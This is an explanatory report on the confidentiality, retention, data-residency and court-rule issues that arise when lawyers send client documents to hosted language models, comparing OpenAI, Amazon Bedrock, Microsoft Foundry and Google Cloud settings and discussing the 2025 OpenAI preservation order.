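# Legal documents in cloud-hosted language models: confidentiality, retention, data location and court rules

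## How legal text reaches a hosted model, and which duties apply to it

Lawyers, litigants and courts use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise case files, compare documents and draft text. They mostly use hosted models, which run on a provider's computers, so the user's text is sent there over the internet. The alternative is to use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and run it on-premises, on computers the institution controls.

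Hosting matters in law because much legal text is confidential. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, judges seal files, and data protection law limits the use of the personal details in most case papers. Nearly all of these rules depend on who receives a text and on what terms, and text sent to a hosted model usually reaches more than one company.

For example, suppose an employee is suing over her dismissal. Her lawyer has drafted her witness statement, which describes a year of meetings and mentions a colleague's illness and a manager's drinking. The lawyer wants a model to put the events in date order and point out gaps.

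### From the lawyer's screen to the model and back

The Illinois ARDC, the agency that registers and disciplines the state's lawyers, gives the example of a PDF reader with a "summarise" button. When the user clicks it, the application sends the document to a model provider through an API, an interface that lets programs exchange text with a hosted model. The provider processes the text and returns a summary, which the application displays. The agency warns that this kind of work rarely stays inside one program, even though it looks that way to the user.

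Legal software works the same way, but with more companies between the firm and the model. If the firm uses Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, the statement and the lawyer's instruction go first to Harvey's own systems. Harvey's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) allows Harvey to use the personal data in the statement only to provide the service and on the firm's instructions. Everyone Harvey authorises to handle the data owes a duty of confidentiality. Harvey must return or delete the data within 30 days of the end of the service or of a reasonable request, and a copy can stay in the product until then. The text may go to the United States unless the firm and Harvey agree on another location.

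Harvey's software may pass on more than the statement. Many AI products search a connected document store for relevant passages and add them to the prompt, a technique Microsoft describes in the documentation for its own service. The prompt for a question about one statement can then include extracts from the client's emails or her personnel file.

The next company to receive the text depends on the model. Harvey's *Subprocessor List* (2026) lists the companies that Harvey uses to handle customers' data. Those for AI are Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and the voice company ElevenLabs. Two more companies supply web browsing, and the publisher LexisNexis supplies legal research, so a lawyer who asks the software to look something up may send words from the case to another recipient. LexisNexis (2026) in turn lists Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that provide AI functions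 for one of its products.

A request may go to an OpenAI model on Microsoft Foundry, a cloud platform that offers models, often made by other companies, under its own contract. Microsoft runs the model and says that OpenAI has no access to the prompts or answers, and that the model itself does not store them. Copies may still remain in two cases. If the software uses a feature that keeps conversation history, the text stays in the customer's Foundry account until the customer deletes it. The customer here is Harvey, not the law firm. Microsoft also checks prompts and outputs for misuse, through automated or human review, which is called abuse monitoring. If its system finds signs of misuse, Microsoft may store a sample of the text for authorised employees to read, though customers can apply for an exemption from that storage and human review.

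Microsoft announced in June 2026 that Anthropic, rather than Microsoft, operates Claude on Microsoft Foundry and acts as the data processor, although the computing takes place in Microsoft's cloud. InfoQ (2026) reported the following month that automatic safeguards can flag text for review by Anthropic's safety staff, and that Claude on Foundry had no European processing zone. It also quoted a single anonymous practitioner on Reddit, who said that a client, a large Dutch bank, forbids the use of Anthropic's models through Foundry because of this arrangement.

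On Amazon Bedrock, the equivalent platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS), model makers cannot enter the accounts that hold their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS does retain text for certain models to detect abuse, but it commits in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* not to share that text with the makers. A lawyer can therefore learn little from the names of the model and the cloud alone, and needs to know who operates the model on that cloud.

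The model's answer returns through the same companies. It restates the witness's account, so it needs the same protection as the draft. By the time the lawyer reads it, there may be copies in the firm's files, in Harvey's systems and, temporarily, in a monitoring store beyond Harvey's systems. The firm has a contract only with Harvey, so what the platform or the model provider may do with the text depends on terms that Harvey negotiated and that the firm may never have seen.

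### Four routes to the same model

The lawyer could also have used the model without legal software. Providers sell the same model under consumer and commercial terms, which differ on training, storage and disclosure.

Paid plans can still fall under consumer terms. Vaquill (2026), a seller of legal data that compared the providers' published terms, found that the paid ChatGPT Plus and Pro plans share conversations for training by default, as the free version does. Anthropic's consumer plans, including the paid ones, allow training unless the user opts out. Google (2026) tells users of its consumer Gemini app that human reviewers see some of the data and asks them not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. By default, OpenAI (2026) does not train on business customers' data or on text sent through its API.

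OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* explains that chats in its Business and Enterprise plans stay in the account until the user deletes them, although the owner of an Enterprise account can set a time limit. Moving a firm's lawyers from private accounts to a business plan addresses the concern that their chats will be used to train models, but it may leave the firm with a larger archive than before.

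| Route | Whose terms apply | Training on the text | What usually remains after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | Model provider's consumer terms | Often on until the user switches it off | Chat history, and any chats that reviewers have selected |
| Business subscription | Model provider's commercial terms | Off by default | Chat history, until deletion or the employer's time limit |
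| Direct API | Model provider's commercial terms | Off by default | Safety logs for a limited period, plus whatever the calling program saves |
| Model on a cloud platform | Cloud platform's terms, in some cases with the model provider as processor | Off by default | Varies with the model and the features in use |

Harvey's customers are on the third or fourth route without having chosen it, since Harvey's software makes the call.

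### Training, retention, human review and compelled disclosure

Vendors like to advertise that they do not train on customers' text. That promise deals with one risk, and three others remain.

Training means that a provider uses the text to adjust a model. The fear is that part of the witness's account could resurface in an answer to a stranger. The word "training" needs care because, as Vaquill points out, a vendor can avoid training the language model on a firm's documents and still use the firm's queries to tune its own search and ranking.

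Retention means storing prompts and outputs after the model has answered. Someone may later steal, read or demand a stored copy. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider agrees not to store prompts or outputs after the request, subject to stated exceptions. The agreement covers only the company that made it. For example, Vaquill reports that Harvey requires ZDR from its model providers but keeps documents in its own product for as long as its customers' settings allow.

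A provider's staff can also review legal text, even if the provider doesn't train a model on it and stores it only briefly. Anthropic's *Using Claude for Legal Work* states that staff can access only text that an automated system has flagged, that a small designated team reads it when the potential harm is serious, and that every instance is logged in a record some customers can inspect. The protection this gives depends on what the system flags. Legal files are difficult to screen because a statement in an assault or child abuse case describes the conduct that a filter for violent or sexual content is meant to detect.

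No contract can rule out compelled disclosure, in which a court or public authority orders a company to hand over what it holds. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced by a newer version, are typical in form. They treat the customer's content as confidential but let Anthropic disclose it where the law or a court order requires, and Anthropic must notify the customer unless the law expressly forbids that. Harvey promises similar notice of requests from law enforcement, and says it will ask for any ban on giving notice to be lifted. Notice gives the customer a chance to object in time, but not the power to veto disclosure.

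The client herself may also receive the demand. In US federal civil cases, Rule 34 lets an opponent request electronic material in a party's "possession, custody, or control", which may include a copy held by a vendor. Rule 37(e) covers parties that fail to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence. Automatic deletion after 30 days helps protect confidentiality, but it can become such a failure once litigation is expected.

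### The lawyer's duty of confidentiality

For American lawyers, the starting point is Model Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association (ABA), a template that states adopt with variations. The rule forbids lawyers to disclose information about a client's case unless the client agrees after a proper explanation (informed consent), the work itself implies permission (the disclosure is "impliedly authorized"), or a listed exception applies. Since 2012 the rule has also required reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access. Official Comment 18 to the rule lists five factors for judging those efforts: how sensitive the information is, how likely disclosure is without further safeguards, how much the safeguards cost, how hard they are to put in place, and how much they interfere with representing clients.

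The ABA's ethics committee applied the rule to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. It was mainly concerned that self-learning tools might disclose one user's input in their answers to another. The committee concluded that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering client information into such a tool, and that boilerplate in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer doesn't need consent if they enter nothing about the case. The committee also told lawyers to read the terms of any tool they use, or otherwise learn who has access to what they enter.

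Lawyers disagree about how far the consent requirement reaches. Steve Leben, a law professor and former appeals judge, argues for a narrow reading in *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession* (2026). He notes that the committee tied consent to tools "designed so that" their output could lead to disclosure. On his reading, the requirement would usually not cover a product whose maker has agreed by contract not to train on inputs, and the lawyer could rely on implied authorisation. He acknowledges that much professional commentary reads the opinion more broadly. The narrow reading fits the committee's stated reason, since a model that is never trained on a statement cannot reproduce it for a stranger. Lawyers would still have to weigh storage, human review and compelled disclosure under the Comment 18 factors, and the result will differ from case to case.

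Leben's larger argument is that the strongest contractual protections come with enterprise products that sole practitioners and people without lawyers often cannot afford. If ethics committees treat those products as the minimum, he writes, they turn a best practice into a disciplinary rule, even though cost is one of the five factors. He notes that Opinion 512 repeats the other factors but omits cost.

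He argues by analogy with email and cloud storage. In 1999 the ABA committee allowed lawyers to send client information by unencrypted email, even though administrators at the email provider could open it, because law and company policy limited their access. Guidance on cloud storage similarly lets lawyers use an outside supplier if they take reasonable care in choosing and supervising it. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, expects AI to be treated the same way.

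The analogy is a good one as far as it goes, but a hosted model differs from a mailbox or a filing cabinet in ways that matter:

- A storage company can hold a file that only the customer has the key to. An ordinary hosted model has to have the text in readable form in order to work on it. Anthropic lets some customers keep the encryption keys to its store of retained text, and acknowledges that this does not stop its safety review.
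- Checking the content for misuse is part of the service. Email companies scan for spam and viruses, so this is a difference of degree, but a scanner for viruses does not put a lawyer's draft in front of a reviewer because of what a witness describes.
- Under consumer terms the text may become training material, a risk that hardly arose when the lawyers of 1999 sent an email.
- Some AI products now act as agents, which carry out several steps on their own and may have standing access to a firm's email, calendars and client files.

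Regulators have mostly kept the reasonable-care standard and adjusted it. The Alabama State Bar says AI creates no new ethical duties and only puts old ones in a new setting. Alaska's Ethics Opinion 2025-1 (April 2025) permits generative AI, according to Internet for Lawyers' list (2026). Leben cites a Texas opinion that warns lawyers against unnecessarily retreating from useful technology, and a Washington opinion that distinguishes consumer tools from those with contractual assurances of confidentiality.

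The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more detailed. It tells lawyers not to enter confidential information into any tool that may present "material risks to confidentiality or security" without the client's informed consent. This is wider than a test based on self-learning, because a tool that trains on nothing can still store or transmit text insecurely. The guidance adds that reasonable efforts require more than trusting a vendor's marketing. For AI agents, it asks lawyers to limit access to client files and tells them not to use set-ups that let the software send client information independently without safeguards and human review. The guidance is advisory, but the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* would add AI duties to the enforceable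 rules.

### Controllers and processors

A client can consent to the use of her own confidential information, but not on behalf of a colleague whose illness is mentioned in her statement. Data protection law governs the use of the colleague's information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 28 requires a binding contract between them. The processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, and delete or return it when the service ends. It needs the controller's authorisation to bring in another processor, must impose the same duties on that processor, and remains liable if that processor fails to meet them.

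Harvey's contract follows this pattern, with the law firm as controller and Harvey as processor. Harvey tells firms that have signed up for notifications about a new subprocessor at least 30 days before the change, and they have 15 days to object on reasonable grounds. Harvey may then offer a workaround. If that fails, either side can end the subscription, with a refund of unused fees, but the firm cannot stop Harvey from adding the subprocessor. Harvey is also a controller in its own right for account and usage data, which it may use to develop new products.

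The firm remains answerable to the colleague. It promises Harvey that it has all the rights and consents needed to supply her data. If she asks Harvey for a copy of the data or for its erasure, Harvey will not address the substance of her request until the firm authorises it.

### Court material with rules of its own

Courts and statutes place restrictions on some documents that a client's consent does not lift. When a judge seals a file, it is closed to the public, and the judge's order determines who may see it. In US lawsuits, a protective order often limits what one side may do with documents the other side hands over. In England, the Civil Procedure Rules generally let the receiving side use such documents only in that case, until someone reads them out in open court or the judge or the owner gives permission.

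English judges commonly send draft judgments to the parties' lawyers in confidence shortly before publication, so that the lawyers can correct minor errors. A lawyer who passes a draft on risks contempt of court. Anyone in England who publishes what happened at a private hearing in a case about children runs a similar risk. Article 10 of the GDPR permits the processing of personal data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where legislation authorises it.

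Leben supports AI in ordinary practice, but the top of his scale covers highly damaging sealed information and documents under a protective order that forbids AI use. He writes that enterprise-level protection or no AI at all may be the only defensible choice for these. A document can also move up the scale without anyone noticing. If the draft witness statement quotes an email that the employer disclosed, the restriction on that email also applies to the quotation.

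### Privilege, work product and waiver

Lawyers have a duty of confidentiality that restricts what they may reveal, and privilege separately protects some communications from disclosure ordered by a court. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client made for the purpose of legal advice. The English counterpart, legal professional privilege, covers these as well as confidential communications with third parties made for the dominant purpose of litigation.

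US work product protection covers material that a party or its lawyer prepares in anticipation of litigation, such as a draft witness statement. An opponent who shows substantial need can sometimes obtain the factual parts, but hardly ever the lawyer's own opinions.

Waiver is the loss of a legal protection through disclosure or other conduct. A client who voluntarily shares privileged advice with an outsider usually loses the privilege, but work product normally stays protected unless it is disclosed to an adversary or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Anthropic maintains that neither protection ends when a lawyer uses a vendor that owes confidentiality and is not an adversary, as with translators or document-review companies, but it acknowledges that no appeal court has yet ruled on the point for AI. Judges in New York and England considered the question in the 2026 cases Heppner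 and Munir.

A lawyer can satisfy Rule 1.6 and still lose an argument about privilege, as Leben warns, because the two rules have different requirements. Both depend on which service terms applied, what the provider kept and who could read it.

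## What retention and location settings do on Amazon Bedrock and the OpenAI API

Customers or their software suppliers control some of the settings that determine how long a provider keeps a legal text, and where. The names of these settings can be misleading. A customer with zero data retention can still leave a complete document on OpenAI's servers, and a customer who chooses storage in Britain may be using a model that runs in another country.

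### Logs and application state on the OpenAI API

Abuse monitoring logs are one of two kinds of data that OpenAI stores for API customers. They may contain prompts and answers, along with information derived from them, such as the results of automated classifiers. OpenAI creates these logs by default for every API feature and keeps them for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or others from harm.

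Application state is data that a feature stores to work, such as the earlier messages in a conversation or a file that a program will search later. How long it lasts depends on the endpoint, which is the address within the API that handles a particular kind of request. The Responses endpoint takes a prompt, returns an answer and can run tools such as file search. OpenAI keeps its response data for at least 30 days unless the calling program sets the "store" option to false. Chat Completions, a simpler endpoint for the same kind of request, has no such default retention period.

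A firm's technical staff could easily miss the 30-day rule for Responses, because OpenAI's summary table gives the retention period as "None" and refers readers to exceptions further down, where the rule appears. Logs are kept for "up to 30 days", which sets a latest date for deletion, but Responses data is kept for "at least 30 days", which sets only an earliest one. A firm that has to tell a court when a copy will be deleted cannot get that date from the documentation.

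### What zero data retention leaves in place

OpenAI offers two controls over its logs, both of which require its approval. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps the customer's content out of the logs, except for images and files in rare cases. All features continue to work, including default storage in the Responses API. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) has the same effect on the logs but also turns off the "store" setting, even if a request turns it on.

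An administrator can apply either control to the whole organisation or to a single project, and can switch both off for one project. A firm that has OpenAI's approval therefore needs to check the settings of the project that a particular tool uses.

Even when ZDR is on, OpenAI keeps uploaded files, vector stores, conversations and the data of its agents feature until the customer deletes them. A vector store is a searchable index of passages from documents. Each passage is converted into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the software can find the passages closest to a question. OpenAI removes a vector store from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes it. Customers can give an uploaded file an expiry date in case they forget to delete it.

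Some data can remain even when a program uses only ZDR-eligible endpoints, most commonly because of prompt caching, which avoids repeating work when several requests begin with the same text. While a model processes a prompt, it computes large arrays of numbers called key/value tensors. OpenAI may store these in encrypted form on the machine that computed them for up to 24 hours. The tensors are derived from the text, though they are not the text itself, so a firm should not tell a court that ZDR leaves no data behind.

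Another exception covers suspected child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them and keeps any suspect image for manual review, whatever the retention setting. Because the exception concerns images, it does not cover a written statement that describes abuse, but it might cover a bundle of exhibits in a criminal or child protection case.

Under what it calls Safety Retention, OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a customer for particular models, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It must tell the customer in writing beforehand. OpenAI may then store text that its classifiers flag as a possible policy breach, and its staff may read that text. A separate arrangement, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, lets OpenAI keep a customer's content in encrypted logs but rules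 out human review unless the law requires it. A firm that promises a client ZDR should therefore make someone responsible for reading OpenAI's notices.

If a model on the OpenAI API uses a tool to call an outside service, such as a connected document system, that service's retention rules, rather than OpenAI's, apply to whatever it receives.

### Bedrock's four retention modes

Amazon Bedrock has a single scale of settings. As AWS's *Data retention* sets out, the customer chooses one of four modes, which run from the strictest to the most permissive:

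- **none**: AWS does not write prompts or answers to durable storage and does not share them with the model's maker.
- **default**: The model's own retention policy applies. AWS may keep text for safety purposes, but the maker does not receive it.
- **aws_review**: AWS may keep text and its staff may read it, where the model's maker requires human review.
- **provider_data_share**: This older mode authorises AWS to share text with the model's maker. AWS states that it does not support such sharing today.

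The retention mode sets the most retention the customer allows, and what AWS keeps within that limit depends on what each model requires. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 works under "none", so AWS does not retain text for review even if the account is set to "aws_review". Claude Fable 5.2 requires human review, so in the same account AWS keeps every prompt and answer for up to 30 days.

Bedrock also has a Responses interface with a "store" option, which can be on by default in modes other than "none". AWS warns that switching it off does not guarantee zero retention, because some models still require a copy, which the customer cannot retrieve, for safety review. It advises customers who need a guarantee to choose "none".

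A customer can set the mode for a project, which is a subdivision of an account, or for the whole account. Each model also has a default. Bedrock checks the project, then the account, then the model's default, and uses the first value other than "inherit". If the project is set to "inherit" and the account to "none", the result is "none". If the project is instead set to "aws_review", the result is "aws_review", even though the account setting is stricter.

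Before running a request, Bedrock checks the customer's mode against "allowed_modes", the list of modes that the model accepts. The list for Claude Fable 5.2 contains only "aws_review" and "provider_data_share", so Bedrock rejects the request with an error if the customer's mode is "none" or "default".

This is an advantage for confidential work, because a lawyer who picks an unsuitable model gets an error message and AWS stores nothing. OpenAI, by contrast, accepts and stores a file that a program uploads, even in a project with ZDR.

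Retention requirements can change quickly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could use it on Bedrock only in "provider_data_share" mode, as an earlier version of AWS's documentation confirms. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in this mode Anthropic stored customers' text for 30 days, with human review. After a dispute over safety monitoring, AWS now keeps the text itself. Accounts that opted in under the old rule still work, but their owners gave broader permission than AWS's current practice needs, and AWS recommends moving them to "aws_review".

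### How an organisation can enforce "none"

A court service or large firm may have dozens of AWS accounts, each with administrators who can change its settings. A service control policy, a rule that applies to all of an organisation's accounts, can prevent such changes. AWS publishes an example that blocks setting any retention mode other than "none" on accounts and projects. Another version permits retention for automated checks but blocks both modes that authorise human review.

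AWS re:Post's *Automate Bedrock Zero Data Retention Across All Accounts in Your Organization* points out that new accounts start at "inherit", and that a policy that blocks changes to the retention setting leaves them there. Someone also has to set "none" in each account. The setting applies to a single AWS Region, a group of data centres in one area, so they have to repeat the step in every Region the organisation uses.

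The same guide includes a script that checks accounts for compliance. Bedrock has two entry points for requests, and on one of them the script accepts an account left at "inherit", even though the model's default then applies and may allow storage. An institution whose rules require "none" would need to change the script so that such an account fails the check.

Enforcing "none" also removes staff access to the Claude Fable models unless AWS and Anthropic approve the account for zero retention. A court may find this acceptable, but the people who choose its models need to know about it before they promise judges a particular one.

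### Data residency: storage and processing

Data residency is a commitment about where saved copies are kept (storage residency), where the model runs (processing residency), or both. A provider can promise to store data in a region without promising to run the model there.

OpenAI lists both separately for each region of its API:

| Region | Storage in the region | Processing in the region |
|---|---|---|
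| United States | Yes | Yes |
| European Economic Area and Switzerland | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes, for a few models |
| United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Yes | No |

In the storage-only regions, OpenAI may process customers' content elsewhere and store it there temporarily. Prompt caching is one reason it may do so.

Storage residency does little for a firm that has ZDR and sends only plain text to an eligible endpoint, because OpenAI then saves almost nothing. The location that matters to this firm is where the model runs, and the British storage option does not determine that.

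To use data residency in any region outside the United States, customers need approval for one of OpenAI's abuse monitoring controls and must sign a contract amendment. OpenAI charges 10% more for residency with eligible models released since 5 March 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra support residency only in the United States and Europe.

OpenAI also excludes "system data" from the commitment. This includes account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests, which reveal who uses the service and how much. It also includes the schema for structured outputs, a template that lists the fields the model should fill in. Field labels such as "date" and "witness" reveal little, but if a programmer puts a party's name or an allegation in a label, that information may leave the region even though the statement being processed stays there.

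On Bedrock, customers can switch on cross-region inference, which lets AWS process a request in a Region other than the one that received it. If the model requires retention, AWS stores the text in the Region where it processed the request. A firm that has chosen a Region for legal reasons therefore has to check which destinations cross-region inference can use, or leave it off. OpenAI's storage regions, by contrast, fix where saved copies are kept, but processing can happen elsewhere.

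### The Ministry of Justice and storage in Britain

The UK Ministry of Justice was the first customer to use OpenAI's British storage. In *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025), OpenAI announced an agreement to give 2,500 ministry employees access to ChatGPT Enterprise, following a pilot that included legal work and document analysis. From 24 October 2025, customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and the API could choose to store their data in the UK.

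In its press release, *OpenAI to expand into UK Data hosting after major growth deal*, the government said that British businesses would be able to host data on "secure, sovereign servers". This was more ambitious than OpenAI's own announcement, which offered an option to "store" data and treated British computing power as a separate project, Stargate UK, intended for specialist uses "where jurisdiction matters".

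OpenAI's later documents support the narrower description. An October 2025 update to *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) describes the UK option as storage "at rest", meaning saved copies. In January 2026 OpenAI began offering to run the models in the customer's region, but only for the United States and Europe. The current list in *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* adds the United Arab Emirates and still omits the UK.

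Under these published terms, a ministry employee's saved chats and files stay in Britain, but the model may run abroad. Neither announcement included a commitment to run it in Britain. The ministry may have privately negotiated stricter terms, but there is no published evidence that it did.

OpenAI's processing residency commitment covers the specialised chips that run the model. Other steps can still take place outside the region. OpenAI's examples include extracting the text from an uploaded PDF or Word file, which involves the whole document. On the cheaper ChatGPT Business plan, safety and abuse monitoring data stays in the United States whichever storage region the customer chooses, according to OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*.

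The contract is hard to trace. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement register, lists a "Foundational AI Tool Licence" for the ministry worth £6,753,400, running from October 2025 to September 2027. The supplier is the technology reseller CDW, and the description does not mention OpenAI. Kirkwood (2025), in *Despite Risks, the UK's Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT*, cites a press report that linked this sum to the ChatGPT agreement. She also argues that British servers do not give Britain control of the data, because American law can apply to data that American companies hold abroad. Her objection would still apply if OpenAI ran the models in London.

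### One sealed statement sent by three routes

Suppose a firm with offices in London and New York holds a 60-page witness statement that a New York judge has sealed. On 1 December 2026 a lawyer wants a summary of it. The sealing order may forbid all the routes below, so this example covers only the copies each would create.

In **Route A**, the New York office pastes the full text into a program that calls OpenAI's Responses endpoint with the default settings. The firm has not arranged zero data retention (ZDR) or data residency.

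In **Route B**, the London office uses an OpenAI project with ZDR and British storage. It uploads the statement as a file, adds it to a vector store and asks questions about it. The firm deletes the file and the vector store when the case settles on 1 March 2027.

**Route C: a Bedrock model that requires review.** The New York office sends the text to Claude Fable 5.2 in "aws_review" mode through an interface that does not save conversations. The request enters Bedrock in Virginia, and cross-region inference sends it to Oregon for processing.

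| Route | Copy | Place | Deletion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Response data, stored as application state | OpenAI's servers, with no promised region | 31 December 2026 at the earliest; no latest date given |
| A | Abuse monitoring log, which may contain the statement and the summary | OpenAI's servers, with no promised region | By 31 December 2026, unless an exception applies |
| A | Cached key/value tensors | The machine that processed the request | By 2 December 2026 |
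| B | The uploaded file, all 60 pages | United Kingdom | 1 March 2027, when the firm deletes it |
| B | The vector store, with searchable passages | United Kingdom | 31 March 2027, 30 days after the firm deletes it |
| B | Cached key/value tensors | The machine that processed the request, possibly outside the UK | Within 24 hours of being stored |
| C | The statement and the summary | Oregon | By 31 December 2026 |

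The firm's own software may keep further copies on every route.

Route B has the strictest retention setting but leaves the longest-lasting copy. The model may receive less of the statement than on the other routes, because file search passes on only the passages that match a question. However, the file and the index hold the whole statement for months, and would hold it indefinitely if nobody deleted them. If the London office had put the text directly into the request, ZDR would have left only the cached tensors. OpenAI also accepts a file sent inside a request, which avoids the separate upload.

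The other routes also have simple remedies. On Route A, setting "store" to false removes the copy that has no deletion deadline, although the log remains. On Route C, the lawyer could choose a model that works under the "none" setting.

Route C leaves a single copy with a clear time limit, but the firm has agreed that people at AWS may read it. How likely they are to do so depends on which part of the documentation applies. For the earlier Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS describes human review of text that a classifier has flagged, but in its general explanation of "aws_review", it says it may review the text of any request. A lawyer responsible for a sealed document should assume the broader rule applies until AWS confirms the narrower one in writing.

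### How Microsoft and Google compare

Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud offer similar controls under other names, with different defaults.

| Service | What abuse monitoring stores by default | Where the stored text stays | How a customer can avoid storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Logs of all use, for up to 30 days | The chosen region, if the customer has residency | Approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR |
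| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the model: all text for Claude Fable, flagged text for OpenAI's closed models, for up to 30 days | The Region that processed the request | A model that works under "none", or approval for ZDR |
| Microsoft Foundry, for models that Microsoft runs | A sample of text after signs of misuse | The geography the customer chose | Approval for modified abuse monitoring |
| Google Cloud | Flagged prompts for most Google models, for up to 90 days; all text for certain outside models, for up to 30 days | The region the customer chose | A master agreement for most Google models; the maker's approval for outside models |

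On Foundry, the type of deployment determines where the model runs. Under a standard deployment, Microsoft processes text within the customer's chosen geography. A "DataZone" deployment allows processing anywhere in the United States or the European Union, depending on the customer's location, and a "Global" deployment allows it wherever Microsoft offers the model. Under all three, stored data stays in the chosen geography, including text held for abuse reviewers. Text under a Global deployment may therefore be processed outside the geography where it is stored, much as with OpenAI's British storage.

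Approved Microsoft customers can check that storage for abuse monitoring is off by looking in the account's settings for a property called "ContentLogging" with the value "false". If storage is on, the property does not appear. Simon (2025), a forum user, noticed in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that Microsoft had removed a sentence limiting storage to 30 days. Microsoft's current explanation of data processing gives no time limit for the abuse monitoring store.

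The type of contract matters more at Google. Google Cloud may store prompts to most of its own models when its classifiers find suspicious activity, but only for customers on its standard online terms. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. A small firm that signs up online therefore gets weaker protection than a large firm with a negotiated agreement, even if both use the same model. Leben raised a similar concern about unequal access to enterprise terms.

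That exemption does not cover the outside models that Google classes as "Advanced AI", which include Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google logs all prompts and responses for these models. To use Claude Fable 5, a Google customer must also agree to share the data with Anthropic, so a sealed statement included in a prompt could reach Anthropic. AWS no longer requires its customers to agree to this sharing.

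Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* also lists steps towards zero retention. Google's Interactions API, which handles conversations, stores them unless the program sets "store" to false. Its Gemini models cache customers' data for up to 24 hours, partly in durable storage, unless an administrator turns caching off. Customers can't turn off retention for some features. If a model uses Google Search to support its answers, Google keeps the search queries derived from the prompts for up to three days. If it uses Google Maps, Google keeps the prompts and answers for 30 days, so a lawyer who asks a model to check an address in a witness's account could create a stored copy without opening any settings.

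Before anyone can use an Advanced AI model in a Google project, a user must accept Google Cloud's safety addendum on the organisation's behalf. The user must confirm that they have the authority to accept it, but the software checks only that their account has the necessary permission, which project administrators have by default. Unless a firm restricts that permission, a member of its technical staff can agree to 30 days' storage of client documents before any lawyer has read the terms.

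## Stored copies kept by court order or left exposed: the OpenAI preservation order and the Filevine flaw

For more than four months in 2025, a New York court order stopped OpenAI from deleting many customers' text after the usual 30 days. The same year, a security researcher found that he could access over 100,000 confidential files through a product of Filevine, a legal software company. A retention setting therefore doesn't guarantee that text will be deleted on schedule or that outsiders can't reach it before then. Both risks exist whether or not anyone trains a model on the text.

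### Why publishers wanted chats that users had deleted

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other news organisations brought similar claims. They object to the use of their articles for training and allege that people use ChatGPT to read the articles without paying. To prove the second allegation, they need records of ChatGPT's responses to users, which OpenAI holds.

OpenAI had stored tens of billions of consumer chats. It erased chats within 30 days if users deleted them or used the Temporary Chat feature. The publishers asked the court to stop these deletions. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set the deleted chats aside or anonymise them.

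On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ..." until further notice. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI complied by keeping users' prompts as well as the model's answers.

Wang explained her concern three days later, in a second order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). She imagined a user who has found a way round the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If such users delete chats more often than others do, the surviving chats will understate how often articles are reproduced. For example, if 5 in every million surviving chats reproduce an article but 50 in every million deleted ones do, a sample of the surviving chats would put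 the rate at 5 per million, and nobody could correct that figure once the deleted chats were gone.

OpenAI (2025) objected in June that the publishers had no evidence that anyone behaved like this. It said they could sample the billions of chats it kept anyway, and had conceded that getting their articles out of ChatGPT was hard. It also argued that the burden fell on people outside the lawsuit, including businesses that had entrusted it with trade secrets and privileged information. According to OpenAI, the publishers' lawyers had known about its deletion practices since February 2024 and had waited ten months to complain.

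Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing the case, rejected the objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright, and he did not require proof that anyone had done so. A low threshold makes some sense for an order to preserve evidence, because a court can lift the order later but cannot recover deleted chats. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that Wang had tried to reassure users at a hearing on 27 May, saying that the order was not permanent and that the data would not become public.

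The inference does not apply well to the API, however. OpenAI told the court that API customers could not choose particular logs to delete, so they could not hide evidence that way. It added that developers use the API to build products such as legal research tools, and that the publishers had never explained why anyone would read newspapers through it. Wang still kept API data within the order.

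### Which accounts the order covered

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API use without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API endpoints under a ZDR agreement.

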